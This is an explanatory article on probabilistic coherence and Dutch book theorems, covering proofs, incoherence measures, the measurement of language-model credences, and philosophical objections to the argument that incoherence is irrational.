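# Probabilistic Coherence in AI Reasoners: Built In or Learned

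## What does it mean for an AI reasoner to be coherent?

A reasoner is probabilistically coherent when its degrees of belief in related claims fit a single probability distribution. The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti named the property in 1937. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* explains, he called degrees of belief coherent when they leave a bettor no way to guarantee a profit, which is equivalent to the definition above.

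Coherence was long a topic mainly for philosophers and statisticians, but it now also concerns engineers because software acts on probabilities from language models. A fact-checking program might flag a claim whenever the model's probability for "the claim is supported" drops below some threshold. *Beyond Calibration* (Li, He and Li, 2026) gives the example of a system that assigns a probability of 0.7 to a claim being supported and 0.6 to its being unsupported, although the two should sum to 1. What the program does then depends on how the question is worded. Engineers can try to prevent this by building the constraint into the system's structure or by training the system until it mostly satisfies it.

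### Credences, atoms and the axioms

A credence is a degree of belief in a claim, written as a number from 0 to 1. The first step in checking whether several credences fit together is to list the atoms, the most specific outcomes that the claims can distinguish. Exactly one atom is true. If the only claim is that it will rain tomorrow, there are two atoms, rain and no rain. Adding the claim that it will be windy gives four atoms.

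Logic can rule out an atom, as in the example of the 1919 eclipse observations in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology*. General relativity implies that the sun bends starlight, so "the theory is true and the light does not bend" is impossible, which leaves three atoms instead of four.

Every claim corresponds to the set of atoms in which it is true. For finitely many atoms, the probability axioms are:

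1. No atom has a credence below 0.
2. The credences in all the atoms add up to 1.
3. The credence in a claim is the sum of the credences in its atoms.

A claim and its negation divide the atoms between them, so their credences must sum to 1. A more specific claim covers only some of the atoms of a broader one, so it cannot have a higher credence. Freedman and Toni (2025) call these rules complementarity and monotonicity and use them to test language models in *Exploring the Potential for Large Language Models to Demonstrate Rational Probabilistic Beliefs*.

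Suppose an agent has credence 0.6 in rain and 0.5 in no rain. Any probability distribution gives x to rain and 1 − x to no rain. The first credence requires x to be 0.6 and the second 0.5, so no distribution fits both. The agent's credences add up to 0.1 too much, and a bettor can use that excess to make a sure profit.

Few reasoners have a credence in every combination of claims, and a strict reading of the axioms counts these gaps as violations. De Finetti and others preferred a weaker requirement, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the extensibility version. It requires only that the gaps could be filled, without changing any existing credence, to produce a probability distribution. This is the useful sense of coherence for a system that answers a few questions and has no recorded opinion on the rest.

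An agent can fail even the weaker requirement when every pair of its answers is compatible. Suppose it has credence 0.6 in rain, 0.6 in wind and 0.1 in both together. Any two of these credences are compatible, so a test that compares answers two at a time would pass this agent. But the three together imply a credence of 0.5 in rain without wind and 0.5 in wind without rain. Adding the 0.1 for both gives 1.1, which leaves −0.1 for neither, and a credence can't be negative.

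### Conditional credence and learning

A conditional credence is a credence in one claim on the supposition that another is true. The standard formula is

Cr(X given E) = Cr(X and E) / Cr(E), provided that Cr(E) is not 0.

Conditionalization is the rule that after an agent learns E and nothing else, its new credence in X should equal its old credence in X given E. The agent sets its credence in every atom that E rules out to 0, then multiplies its credences in the remaining atoms by a common factor so that they sum to 1. Here is the calculation for a coherent agent who learns that tomorrow will be windy.

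| Atom | Before | After learning "windy" |
|---|---|---|
| Rain and wind | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Rain, no wind | 0.2 | 0 |
| Wind, no rain | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Neither | 0.3 | 0 |

When the reasoner learns that it is windy, its credence in rain rises from 0.6 to 0.8. Rain with wind is still four times as probable as wind without rain, as it was before. This ratio should stay the same because both possibilities include wind, so learning that it is windy is not evidence for one over the other.

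Coherence constrains an agent's credences only at a given time, so an agent could be coherent on both Monday and Tuesday even if its credences changed arbitrarily overnight. Conditionalization constrains how credences change, but even the two requirements together don't determine which credences an agent should start with. Two coherent agents that conditionalize can therefore respond differently to seeing a hundred black ravens. Depending on their starting credences, one may become more confident that the next raven is black while the other becomes less confident.

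### Coherence, accuracy and calibration

Coherence does little to determine which credences to have, so a coherent reasoner can be badly wrong. A forecaster who is certain that Sydney is the capital of Australia has credence 1 in that claim and 0 in its negation. These credences are coherent because they fit a probability distribution that puts all its weight on a false atom. An incoherent agent can also be more accurate than a coherent one in a particular case. If it rains, an agent with credence 0.6 in rain and 0.5 in no rain is closer to the truth on both claims than a coherent agent with 0.1 and 0.9.

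A model is calibrated if its stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so that about 70 percent of the claims it gives a probability of 0.7 turn out to be true. Calibration is the usual measure of a language model's confidence, but it is a fairly lenient one. In *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026) point out that a model which always states its own average accuracy is perfectly calibrated, even though that number gives no information about any particular question. They also note that calibration depends on which questions are included. A model that is calibrated on a full set of questions is miscalibrated on the subset it got wrong.

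A calibrated forecaster can contradict itself. Suppose the evidence supports 70 of 100 claims, and a model answers 0.7 every time it is asked "Is this claim supported?" The model is calibrated on that question. But if it answers 0.6 when asked "Is this claim not supported?" about the same claims, each pair of answers sums to 1.3 instead of 1.

A calibration test on the second form would have caught this mistake, since only 30 of the claims are unsupported, but such a test does not always catch incoherence. Suppose a model is given ten claims, five of which are supported. On the first form it answers 0.5 for all ten. On the second it answers 0 for the five supported claims and 1 for the five unsupported ones. Its answers on both forms are perfectly calibrated, yet the two answers sum to 0.5 for each supported claim and 1.5 for each unsupported one, instead of 1. Calibration tests can miss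 this because they average over many claims, whereas incoherence is a conflict between answers about the same claim or logically related ones.

### Which number is a language model's credence?

So far we have taken the agent's credences as given, but with a language model it is not obvious which numbers to check for coherence. A language model is a neural network that takes text as input and computes, for every token (a word or a piece of one) in its vocabulary, the probability that this token comes next. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, describe the final step, in which the network converts a raw score for each token into numbers between 0 and 1 that sum to 1. Every language model is therefore automatically coherent over claims of the form "the next token is such-and-such". But those are claims about text, so this does not show that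 the model is coherent about rain, which is what the user asked about.

Researchers measure a model's credence about the world in three main ways. They can ask it a yes-or-no question and take the probability of the answer token "yes", or estimate that probability by asking many times and counting the yes answers. They can ask the model to state its credence as a number. Or they can train a probe, a small classifier that uses the network's hidden states (the intermediate numbers it computes) to predict whether the answer is right.

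The first two could differ even in a perfect model. *Express Your Doubts* (Wagner and Abend, 2025) shows why with a coin that lands heads 60 percent of the time. A model that imitates human text will produce "heads" about as often as people write it, whatever the coin's bias. A model that tries to predict the toss correctly should put all of its probability on "heads", because always guessing heads is right 60 percent of the time, while mixing the guesses 60 to 40 is right only 52 percent of the time. The number 0.6 is the right output only when somebody asks for the probability of heads. Wagner and Abend conclude that the written number is the theoretically sound choice.

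In practice, written confidence has its own problems. Tran (2026), in *Not One Belief*, put 200 trivia questions to Qwen2.5-7B, a small model with downloadable weights, and then asked it to answer again. Accuracy hardly changed, but the average written confidence fell by 0.10, while the likelihood of the answer's tokens rose by 0.14 and the probe's reading rose by 0.15. Tran also had the model judge whether its own answer was true and read the probability of the token for "true", which did not change. So two measures that both rely on token probabilities disagreed. The exact pattern was specific to this model, but the signals also diverged in the four others that Tran checked.

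Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, examined five models of the same family. The models' written confidence was almost unrelated to the confidence measured by probes and repeated sampling, with a rank correlation of 0.086, although those two measures agreed moderately with each other in most cases. Written confidence also depended heavily on elicitation, the procedure, including wording and format, used to obtain a credence from a model. On a scale from 0 to 100, the models gave a confidence of at least 90 in 13,121 of 15,000 responses. In another format, a correct answer earned one point, an error lost two, and passing scored zero, so answering raises the expected score whenever the credence is above two thirds. The models nonetheless passed on 26.8 percent of the questions where they had claimed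 90 or more.

All of these models are small by the standards of late 2026, and larger ones may be more consistent. But the gap also appears outside trivia. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) found that the token probabilities of an answer accounted for about 5 percent of the variation in a model's stated confidence. In a model trained for forecasting, *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) found the probe better calibrated than the written probability, and only 70 percent of the answers to which the model had assigned a probability of 0.93 were correct. Researchers have not settled which reading of a model's confidence is best in general. Earlier comparisons reached opposite conclusions, and *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) showed that the best reading can change with the measuring procedure even when the answers stay the same.

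Language models may not have credences at all. Keeling and Street think it plausible that they do but regard the evidence as inconclusive, and they warn that the usual techniques might fail to track credences even if they exist. Hase, Bansal and their co-authors (2024) propose an account that assigns strength of belief from next-token probabilities alone. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) instead treats a belief as a hidden state behind the answers to many prompts, so each prompt measures it more or less well.

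Matta and colleagues observe that a violation of coherence may arise because the model's underlying beliefs conflict or because the method of reading them distorts coherent beliefs. Both explanations are possible for any report of incoherence, including the finding in *Latent Coherence* (2026) that seven leading models differ about 4.5-fold in how coherent they are. Either problem makes the numbers unusable as probabilities, but anyone trying to repair the system needs to know which one it has.

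### Built-in and learned enforcement

Built-in enforcement means designing the model, or the system around it, so that the credences it outputs over a specified set of claims are always coherent. In the rain example, the program asks the model only for the probability of rain, and one line of code subtracts the answer from 1 to get the probability of no rain. If the model outputs 0.6 for rain, the program assigns 0.4 to no rain.

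The main limit of a structural guarantee is that it covers only the claims that the structure represents. Jev, a commercial model from TypeSafe, returns probabilities instead of text. Asked which of several listed options applies, it returns a distribution over them, so the probabilities sum to 1. But nothing in its structure connects separate questions. When Li and colleagues asked it about three mutually exclusive labels in separate yes-or-no questions, the three probabilities summed to 1.14 on average.

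Matta and colleagues found the same limit with a method that samples 16 answers and uses the share that agree as the confidence. These shares sum to 1 by construction. But on 31 percent of two-step questions, the method gave higher confidence to the whole question than to the second step asked alone with the first step's answer supplied. Getting the whole question right requires getting the second step right, so confidence in the whole question should not be higher.

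Learned enforcement means training a model so that its credences tend to be coherent, with no structural guarantee. For example, a developer might ask the model during training for the probability of rain and the probability of no rain, then penalize the squared difference between their sum and 1. If the model answers 0.6 and 0.5, the penalty is 0.01. The appeal of this approach is that the model may also become more coherent about claims that nobody listed in advance. The main difficulty is that training lowers the penalty on the questions it uses but doesn't guarantee coherence on new ones, so the model can still assign 0.6 to a new claim and 0.5 to its negation.

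## What do the Dutch book theorems prove?

In his 1926 essay *Truth and Probability*, Frank Ramsey remarked in passing that someone whose degrees of belief broke the laws of probability could "have a book made against him by a cunning bettor" and would lose whatever happened. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that philosophers still disagree about what he meant to show by this. In his main argument, he proved that anyone whose preferences among options satisfy certain axioms chooses as if guided by degrees of belief that obey the laws of probability.

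De Finetti developed his theory without knowing of Ramsey's, and his 1937 paper gave the theorem that a finite set of credences is coherent if and only if nobody can make a Dutch book against it. A Dutch book is a set of bets, each fair by the agent's own credences, that together lose the agent money whatever happens. The name comes from professional bookmakers, according to Sherman Lehman's *On confirmation and rational betting* (1955).

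### Credences as prices

Suppose a ticket pays 1 if it rains tomorrow and nothing otherwise. The theorems assume that an agent with credence 0.6 in rain will either buy or sell this ticket for 0.60, whichever the bettor chooses. The trade is fair by the agent's credences, because a buyer has a 0.6 chance of gaining 0.40 and a 0.4 chance of losing 0.60, for an expected gain of zero.

The bettor also chooses the stake b, the amount the ticket pays if the claim is true. A bettor who buys a ticket on a claim in which the agent has credence p gains b(1 − p) if the claim is true and loses bp if it is false. A negative b means the bettor sells the ticket.

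Another assumption is that an agent's price for a set of tickets is the sum of its prices for each one. An agent who would pay 0.60 for one ticket and 0.50 for another will pay 1.10 for both. *The Mathematics of Dutch Book Arguments*, a post on the philosophy blog M-Phi, calls this the Package Principle.

The agent from the previous section has credence 0.6 in rain and 0.5 in no rain. The bettor sells this agent one ticket on each claim, for a total of 1.10. Exactly one ticket will pay 1, so the agent loses 0.10 whether or not it rains. If the two credences had summed to 0.90, the bettor would have bought both tickets from the agent and made the same profit. The bettor doesn't need to know anything about the weather in either case.

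The bettor can similarly exploit violations of each probability axiom. If an agent has credence 1.2 in a claim, the bettor sells it a ticket for 1.20 that can never pay more than 1. If the credence is −0.1, the agent will pay the bettor 0.10 to take a ticket on which the agent may later owe 1. If the agent has credence 0.9 in a claim that is true in every atom, the bettor buys the ticket for 0.90 and collects 1. Suppose instead that two claims exclude each other, and the agent has credence 0.3 in one, 0.4 in the other and 0.6 in "one or the other". The bettor sells the two separate tickets for a total of 0.70 and buys the combined one for 0.60. The payoffs cancel, so the bettor keeps 0.10.

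These recipes work only if the agent has a credence in every claim that the broken axiom connects, and some agents may not. In the earlier example, the agent has credence 0.6 in rain, 0.6 in wind and 0.1 in both together, but no stated credence in "rain without wind". A Dutch book still exists. The bettor sells the agent a rain ticket and a wind ticket for 0.60 each and buys a ticket on "rain and wind" from it for 0.10, so the agent pays 1.10 on balance. If there is only rain or only wind, the agent collects 1 and loses 0.10 overall. If there are both, it collects 2 and owes 1, so it again loses 0.10. If there is neither, it collects nothing and loses the full 1.10.

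### Why every incoherent set of credences has a Dutch book

De Finetti's theorem guarantees that such a book exists for any incoherent credences in finitely many claims, with or without gaps. The proof is geometric, an approach that *The Mathematics of Dutch Book Arguments* credits to de Finetti.

1. Treat the agent's credences as the coordinates of a point c, with one coordinate for each claim. Each atom is also a point, w, whose coordinate is 1 for every claim true in that atom and 0 for every false one. In the rain example the agent is at (0.6, 0.5), and the two atoms are at (1, 0) and (0, 1).

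2. The coherent credences are exactly the weighted averages of the atoms' points. The weights are the probabilities of the atoms. By the axioms, the credence in a claim is the total weight of its atoms, and this is also the claim's coordinate in the weighted average. Together these averages form a convex set, meaning that the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. In the rain example the set is the line segment from (1, 0) to (0, 1).

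3. If c is incoherent, it lies outside this set. Let c* be the point of the set nearest to c, and let S = c − c*. Here c* is (0.55, 0.45) and S is (0.05, 0.05).

4. Use the coordinates of S as stakes, so that the agent buys a ticket with that stake on each claim, or sells one where the coordinate is negative. Write S·c for the sum of the products of matching coordinates. The agent pays S·c and receives S·w in atom w, for a net gain of S·(w − c).

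5. For every atom, S·(w − c*) is at most 0. If it were positive for some atom, a small enough step from c* straight towards that atom would end closer to c. The step would also stay inside the set, because the set is convex. But c* is already the nearest point, so no such atom exists.

6. The agent's net gain S·(w − c) equals S·(w − c*) − S·(c − c*). The first term is at most 0. The quantity being subtracted is S·S, the sum of the squared stakes, which is positive. The agent therefore loses at least S·S in every atom.

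In the rain example, S·S is 0.005, the difference between the 0.055 the agent pays for the tickets and the 0.05 they return. Multiplying the stakes by 20 gives the original book with its loss of 0.10. The proof uses a boundary through c* at right angles to S. The agent's credences are on one side of this boundary, with no atoms on that side. Mathematicians call this separating a point from a convex set.

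### Why coherent credences have none

The Dutch book theorem alone gives no reason to prefer coherence, because it doesn't rule out Dutch books against coherent agents. The converse theorem shows that if an agent's credences are coherent, no finite set of bets at the agent's prices guarantees a loss. John Kemeny, in *Fair bets and inductive probabilities*, and Lehman proved the converse independently in 1955.

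If c is coherent, it is a weighted average of the atoms' points. For any stakes S, the agent's net gain at the point w is S·(w − c), and averaging these gains with the same weights gives S·(c − c) = 0. If the agent lost money in every atom, this average would be negative, so there is at least one atom in which the agent does not lose money.

How much protection this gives depends on the list of atoms. Suppose an agent doesn't realize that general relativity implies the bending of starlight, and has credence 0.1 in "the theory is true and the light does not bend". Its credences may be coherent over four atoms, the combinations of the theory being true or false and the light bending or not. But one of those atoms is impossible, so if the agent pays 0.10 for a ticket on it, it is certain to lose the money. The two theorems hold when "whatever happens" means "in every atom on the list" and the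 same list defines coherence.

The restriction to finitely many bets also matters. Vann McGee (1999) constructed an infinite series of bets, each with a positive expected value, that together guarantee a loss. The bets work against a coherent agent that spreads its credence over infinitely many possibilities and puts no upper limit on the value of a prize.

Even with finitely many bets, a coherent agent can accept a bet that might lose money and can't make any. An agent with credence 1 in rain will pay 1 for the rain ticket, so it breaks even if it rains and loses the 1 if it stays dry. This is not a Dutch book, because the loss isn't certain. Abner Shimony proposed a stricter standard that forbids it. His definition, which *On Falling Short of Strict Coherence* (1968) quotes, says that credences fail if some set of bets might lose the agent money and can't make it any. Giving every atom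 a credence above 0 is enough to meet this standard, because the weighted average in the proof then can't be 0 if some atoms bring losses and none bring gains. Kemeny showed that one extra axiom is exactly what Shimony's standard requires, and he called that axiom "highly controversial".

### How incoherent is an agent?

De Finetti's theorem separates coherent credences from incoherent ones but doesn't measure how incoherent they are. Credences of 0.9 in both a claim and its negation are surely more incoherent than credences of 0.6 and 0.41. The size of the sure loss can't measure this difference by itself, because doubling every stake doubles the loss without changing the credences. Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane (1998), in *Two Measures of Incoherence*, therefore divided the loss by the money that one side would have to set aside to cover the bets.

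*Measures of incoherence* (2002) compares different divisors for the sure loss, and the choice affects the result. In the rain example the sure loss is 0.10. Dividing it by 1.10, the most the agent could lose on the two tickets taken separately, gives about 0.09. Dividing by the larger stake gives 0.10, and dividing by the sum of the stakes gives 0.05. The first method gives odd results near certainty. If an agent has credence 0.99 in a proposition that is certain to be true and sells a ticket on it, the most it can lose is 0.01, and it does lose 0.01, so the ratio is 1, the same as for an agent with credence 0.5. Dividing by the total stake gives 0.01 for the first agent and 0.5 for the second.

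The version that divides by the total stake is the arbitrage profit: the largest profit a bettor can guarantee against the stated credences per unit of total stake. Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, proposed it for evaluating and training language models, and Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, put it to use. Write pᵢ for the credence in claim i and bᵢ for the bettor's stake on it, and let Mᵢⱼ be 1 if claim i is true in atom j and 0 if it is false. The arbitrage profit is

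the maximum over stakes b of the minimum over atoms j of Σᵢ bᵢ(Mᵢⱼ − pᵢ), provided that Σᵢ |bᵢ| ≤ 1.

The inner minimum is the bettor's profit in the worst atom, and the bettor picks the stakes that make this profit as large as possible. The bettor can find these stakes with a linear program, which maximizes a linear quantity under linear constraints. Here the program maximizes the guaranteed profit t, while requiring that the profit in every atom is at least t and that the stakes stay within their limit. Standard software solves such problems, although the number of atoms can grow very quickly with the number of claims.

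Andrews and Sarkar give an example from a language model's forecasts of a stock's return. The model gave probabilities of 0.4000 and 0.3833 to two neighbouring ranges, but 0.8167 to the two ranges combined, which is 0.0334 more than their sum. The bettor buys tickets on the separate ranges and sells one on the combined range. The payouts always cancel, so the bettor keeps the difference in price. With a stake of one third on each claim, the guaranteed profit is about 0.011.

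The arbitrage profit can also be described without reference to betting, as the smallest number d such that the agent could become coherent by changing each credence by at most d. In the rain example d is 0.05, because 0.6 and 0.5 can become 0.55 and 0.45, and any other pair that sums to 1 would require a larger change to one of the credences. For the agent with 0.6 in rain, 0.6 in wind and 0.1 in both, d is one thirtieth, or about 0.033, with the first two credences falling by that amount and the third rising by it.

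Half of the proof uses only the converse theorem. Let q be any coherent set of credences in the same claims. The bettor's profit at the agent's prices p equals the profit from the same bets at prices q, plus Σᵢ bᵢ(qᵢ − pᵢ). By the converse theorem, the first term is zero or negative in at least one atom. The second term is the same in every atom, and because the stakes sum to at most 1, it cannot exceed the largest gap between q and p on any single claim. The guaranteed profit is therefore at most that gap for every coherent q, including the one nearest to p.

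We still need to show that the bettor can reach this limit. Suppose an opponent chooses the probabilities of the atoms, and thereby q, while the bettor chooses the stakes. If the opponent goes first, the bettor's best reply is to put the whole stake on the claim with the largest gap, so the opponent should choose the q that makes this gap as small as possible. If the bettor goes first, the opponent replies by putting all the probability on the bettor's worst atom, which gives the arbitrage profit. The expected profit is linear in each player's choice, so by the minimax theorem the order makes no difference, and the arbitrage profit equals the smallest possible value of the largest gap.

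Computer scientists had developed the same kind of measure in a separate literature. They measured how inconsistent a database of probabilities is by finding the smallest change that would make it consistent. De Bona and Finger (2014), in *Notes on measuring inconsistency in probabilistic logic*, showed that the measures of this kind that linear programs can compute correspond to measures based on Dutch books, including that of Schervish and colleagues.

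De Bona and Finger also proved that no measure of incoherence can change smoothly with the credences, be zero exactly when they are coherent, and be unaffected by credences outside every minimal conflicting set. A conflicting set is minimal if removing any member makes the rest coherent. Suppose an agent has credence 0.6 in "rain and wind" and 0.5 in "rain without wind". The two claims exclude each other, so their credences cannot sum to 1.1, and the arbitrage profit is 0.05. Now add a credence of 0.8 in rain. It is compatible with either of the others alone, so it belongs to no minimal conflicting set. Yet it doubles the arbitrage profit to 0.10, because the first two credences must now also sum to the third.

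The arbitrage profit therefore depends on which claims are available to bet on. Adding a claim never lowers the profit, since the bettor doesn't have to bet on it. A profit of zero on a short list of claims doesn't show that the agent would stay coherent on a longer one.

### A Dutch book over time

All of these bets take place at one time, so they don't constrain how credences change. David Lewis devised a Dutch book against agents who plan to depart from conditionalization, and Paul Teller first reported it in print in 1973. The version below uses the three-bet structure of William Talbott's example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy and the numbers from the weather table in the previous section.

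The agent has credence 0.5 in wind and 0.4 in rain and wind together, so its credence in rain given wind is 0.8. Tomorrow morning the agent will learn only whether it is windy. If it is, conditionalization would raise the agent's credence in rain from 0.6 to 0.8, but this agent plans to stay at 0.6 whatever it learns. The bettor arranges the following bets.

1. Today the agent pays 0.10 for a ticket that pays 0.20 if it is windy.
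2. Today the agent pays 0.80 for a conditional ticket on rain. It pays 1 if there is rain and wind, and the bettor refunds the price if there is no wind.
3. Tomorrow, if it is windy, the agent sells the bettor an ordinary rain ticket for 0.60.

Each bet is fair by the agent's credences at the time. The price of the conditional ticket follows from ordinary tickets, since a ticket paying 1 for "rain and wind" costs 0.40 and a ticket paying 0.80 for "no wind" also costs 0.40. Together they cost 0.80 and have the payoffs of the conditional ticket. The agent's gains and losses are:

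| | No wind | Wind and rain | Wind, no rain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bet 1 | −0.10 | +0.10 | +0.10 |
| Bet 2 | 0 | +0.20 | −0.80 |
| Bet 3 | 0 | −0.40 | +0.60 |
| Total | −0.10 | −0.10 | −0.10 |

If it is windy, the second and third bets amount to buying a rain ticket for 0.80 and selling it back for 0.60, which costs the agent 0.20. The first bet spreads this loss so that the agent also loses when there is no wind. In general, the sure loss is the gap between the planned and conditional credences, multiplied by the credence in the evidence, so here it is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10. If the agent had planned to raise its credence above 0.8, the bettor would have reversed the two bets on rain but still sold the agent the ticket on wind.

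*The Mathematics of Dutch Book Arguments* adapts the proof by separation to this case by replacing the atoms with the agent's planned future credences. If the agent conditionalizes, its present credences are a weighted average of the planned ones. In the weather example, 0.6 in rain is the average of 0.8 after learning of wind and 0.4 after learning of no wind. If the present credences lie outside the set of such averages, the agent will buy some set of tickets today and sell it back tomorrow at a lower total price, whatever it learns. Brian Skyrms proved the converse in 1987: an agent who conditionalizes avoids a book of this kind.

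The diachronic theorem needs more assumptions than the one about credences at a single time. The possible pieces of evidence must form a partition, meaning that exactly one of them is true, and the agent must know in advance what they are. In the example they are "windy" and "not windy". The agent must learn which one is true and nothing more. If it also heard thunder, conditionalizing on everything it had learned could give a credence in rain other than 0.8. The agent must also be willing to trade at its credences on both days.

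Above all, the agent must have settled on its updating rule before the evidence arrives, and the bettor must know the rule. The bettor has to decide today whether to sell the conditional ticket or buy it, and the right choice depends on whether tomorrow's credence will be below or above 0.8. Bas van Fraassen pointed out that without such a commitment the bettor has no strategy that guarantees a profit. The theorem therefore applies to an agent that plans to depart from conditionalization, but not to one that departs without a plan and finds itself at 0.6 tomorrow.

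### Prices, payoffs and "ought"

The Dutch book theorems are conditional statements about prices and payoffs. If an agent buys and sells at prices equal to its credences, and prices any package of trades at the sum of its parts, then there is a finite set of trades that loses it money in every atom exactly when its credences are incoherent. If the agent also has a fixed and known plan for responding to a known partition of evidence, and that plan departs from conditionalization on evidence with positive credence, then there is such a set of trades spread over time.

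Neither statement implies that anyone will offer the trades or that the agent will lose money. In the rain example, a bettor who took the wrong side of both tickets would give the agent a certain profit of 0.10. The theorems also contain no claims about what an agent ought to do. *The Mathematics of Dutch Book Arguments* divides the argument for coherence into three premises. One is the theorem together with its converse. Another is that an agent with credence 0.6 in rain ought to pay 0.60 for the ticket. The last is that an agent is irrational if it makes decisions that are sure to lose money when it could have avoided them. The philosophical dispute is over these last two premises, which no theorem about prices can establish.

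## Do the theorems show that incoherence is irrational?

De Finetti's theorem is about prices. To get from it to a conclusion about rational belief, we need further premises about how an agent's credences, prices and losses relate. Alan Hájek's survey *Dutch Book Arguments* gives the argument in steps much like these:

1. An agent's credence in a claim is its price for a ticket that pays 1 if the claim is true.
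2. If an agent's prices violate the probability axioms, some set of bets at those prices loses it money whatever happens.
3. If there is such a set of bets, the agent is vulnerable to a loss whatever happens.
4. An agent with this vulnerability is irrational.
5. Therefore, an agent with incoherent credences is irrational.

Hájek doesn't question premise 2, which is the theorem, but he reports objections to each of the other three premises. The word "irrational" in the conclusion is also ambiguous. A defender of coherence wants to show that the beliefs themselves are faulty, and a financial penalty can't show that on its own. The philosopher David Christensen imagined a Bayesian Thought Police that tortures anyone whose credences violate the axioms. The threat of torture would give people an excellent reason to become coherent, but no reason to think that incoherent beliefs are bad as beliefs.

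### Credences and betting prices

Ramsey and de Finetti made premise 1 true by defining credences in terms of betting preferences. On this view, to have credence 0.6 in rain is to be willing to trade the rain ticket at 0.60. De Finetti thought that a quantity had no clear meaning unless its definition included a way to measure it. Christensen (1996), in *Dutch-Book Arguments Depragmatized*, notes that philosophers now widely reject such definitions of physical quantities such as temperature and psychological ones such as belief.

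Without the definition, premise 1 is a claim about how agents behave, and it has many exceptions. A ticket on a claim that nobody can verify is worth nothing, however confident its owner is in the claim. In another example, which Hájek adapts from Colin Howson, someone thinks that if the CIA were spying on him, he would probably never know. His credence in knowing, given that the CIA is spying on him, is therefore low. But he would pay a lot for a conditional bet on knowing, because the bet takes effect only once somebody has established that the CIA is spying on him, and by then he will know.

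Premise 1 also requires that each unit of money be worth as much to the agent as the last. Someone who has 0.50 and needs 1 for the bus home might sensibly pay the whole 0.50 for a ticket with a 0.3 chance of paying 1. The usual reply is to make the bets in units of utility, a measure of how much the agent values an outcome. But the standard way to define utility is through a theorem about preferences, such as Ramsey's. If we accept that theorem's axioms, we already have an argument for coherence and don't need the one about betting.

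Even in the right units, an incoherent agent can work out a fair price in more than one way. Take the agent with credence 0.6 in rain and 0.5 in no rain. The usual calculation puts its chance of losing on the rain ticket at 1 − 0.6 = 0.4, but the agent could instead use its own credence in no rain, 0.5. A rain ticket at price c then has an expected gain of 0.6(1 − c) − 0.5c, which is zero when c is about 0.545. The same method gives a price of about 0.455 for the other ticket. The two prices sum to 1, so no bettor can make a sure profit from this pair, even though the credences are incoherent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the general worry that it is unclear why an incoherent agent must accept the standard rule, and how much of the case for coherence that rule already assumes.

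The most promising way to defend premise 1 is to read it as a norm. Other things being equal, an agent with credence 0.6 in rain ought to regard 0.60 as a fair price, even if it would never make the trade. Christensen's version of the argument starts from such a norm.

### The package principle

Premise 3 is less trivial than it looks, because it relies on the package principle, by which the prices of separate bets add up. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a case where they don't. A person has 4 dollars and needs 2 for the bus. He would stake 2 dollars on either of two bets for the chance to buy a magazine for the ride, but he wouldn't stake 2 on each, because if he lost both he would have to walk home.

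Changing the currency doesn't remove every case of this kind, because placing one bet can affect the outcome of another. In one of Hájek's examples, a man is confident that Labour will win the election and that his wife is in a good mood. But she hates his betting on politics, so if he bets on Labour he should become less confident about her mood. Excluding such cases from the theorem doesn't solve the problem, because an agent's only incoherent credences might be in claims of this kind, and then there would be no permitted Dutch book against that agent.

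Frederic Schick attacked the package principle in 1986. One reason to doubt the principle is that it comes close to assuming the additivity axiom. Suppose that two claims, A and B, cannot both be true. A ticket on A and a ticket on B together pay exactly what a single ticket on "A or B" pays, so an agent that cares only about payoffs should value the pair and the single ticket equally. Under the package principle, the pair is worth the sum of the two tickets' prices, so the "A or B" ticket must have that price too. If prices are credences, this is the additivity axiom, derived without mentioning a bettor or a loss. Anyone who doubts additivity therefore has the same reason to doubt the package principle.

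An agent that rejects the principle can also avoid the book in the rain example. Suppose it has already paid 0.60 for the rain ticket, and the bettor offers the no-rain ticket for 0.50. With both tickets it would collect exactly 1 after paying 1.10, so it declines the second one. Schwarz argues more generally, in *Spelling out a Dutch Book argument*, that if an agent cares about the net result of all its trades, it is not clear why it ought to make every trade in the book.

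The principle has clear counterexamples when there are infinitely many choices. Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne imagined that Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces and lets Eve take as many as she likes. She most wants to stay in the Garden, and then to have as much apple as possible. If she takes infinitely many pieces, she has to leave. Each piece is worth taking whichever others she takes, but taking all of them is worse than taking none.

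The objection doesn't apply to books that consist of a single bet. An agent with credence 1.2 in a claim, or 0.9 in one that is true in every atom, loses money on one ticket. Premise 3 is therefore secure for those violations but doubtful for violations of additivity, such as the one in the rain example. The principle is still plausible for an agent that values money linearly and whose bets don't affect each other, but this assumes something about the agent's values as well as its beliefs.

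### Sure losses and sure gains

The obvious objection to premise 4 is that there may be no bettor, or that the agent can refuse to trade. The mere possibility of a loss is a weak reason to change one's beliefs, though whether real agents would lose money is a separate question. Hájek remarks that people can die painfully in Venice only if they go there, but that this is hardly a reason to stay away.

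Hájek also raised an objection from symmetry. The agent in the rain example loses 0.10 if it buys both tickets at its own prices, for a total of 1.10. If it sells both at those prices, it collects 1.10 and pays out 1, so it gains 0.10 whether or not it rains. Hájek called such a set of bets a Good Book or a Czech Book, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses the second name. Every Dutch book becomes a Good Book if the agent takes the other side of each bet, so incoherent agents have both kinds of book available and coherent agents have neither. If the possibility of a sure loss is a reason to be coherent, the possibility of a sure gain seems to be an equally good reason to be incoherent.

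His repair replaces "fair" with "fair or favourable". An agent with credence 0.6 in rain should accept a rain ticket at 0.60, but it should be even happier to buy one at 0.55. Suppose a coherent agent with credence 0.6 in rain and 0.4 in no rain is offered the rain ticket for 0.55 and the no-rain ticket for 0.40. It can buy both for 0.95 and collect 1, for a sure gain of 0.05, so coherent agents can have Good Books too. They still can't have Dutch books, because no set of bets with expected values of zero or more can lose money in every atom. Incoherent agents can have both, so the only remaining difference between coherent and incoherent agents is the possibility of a sure loss, which counts in favour of coherence.

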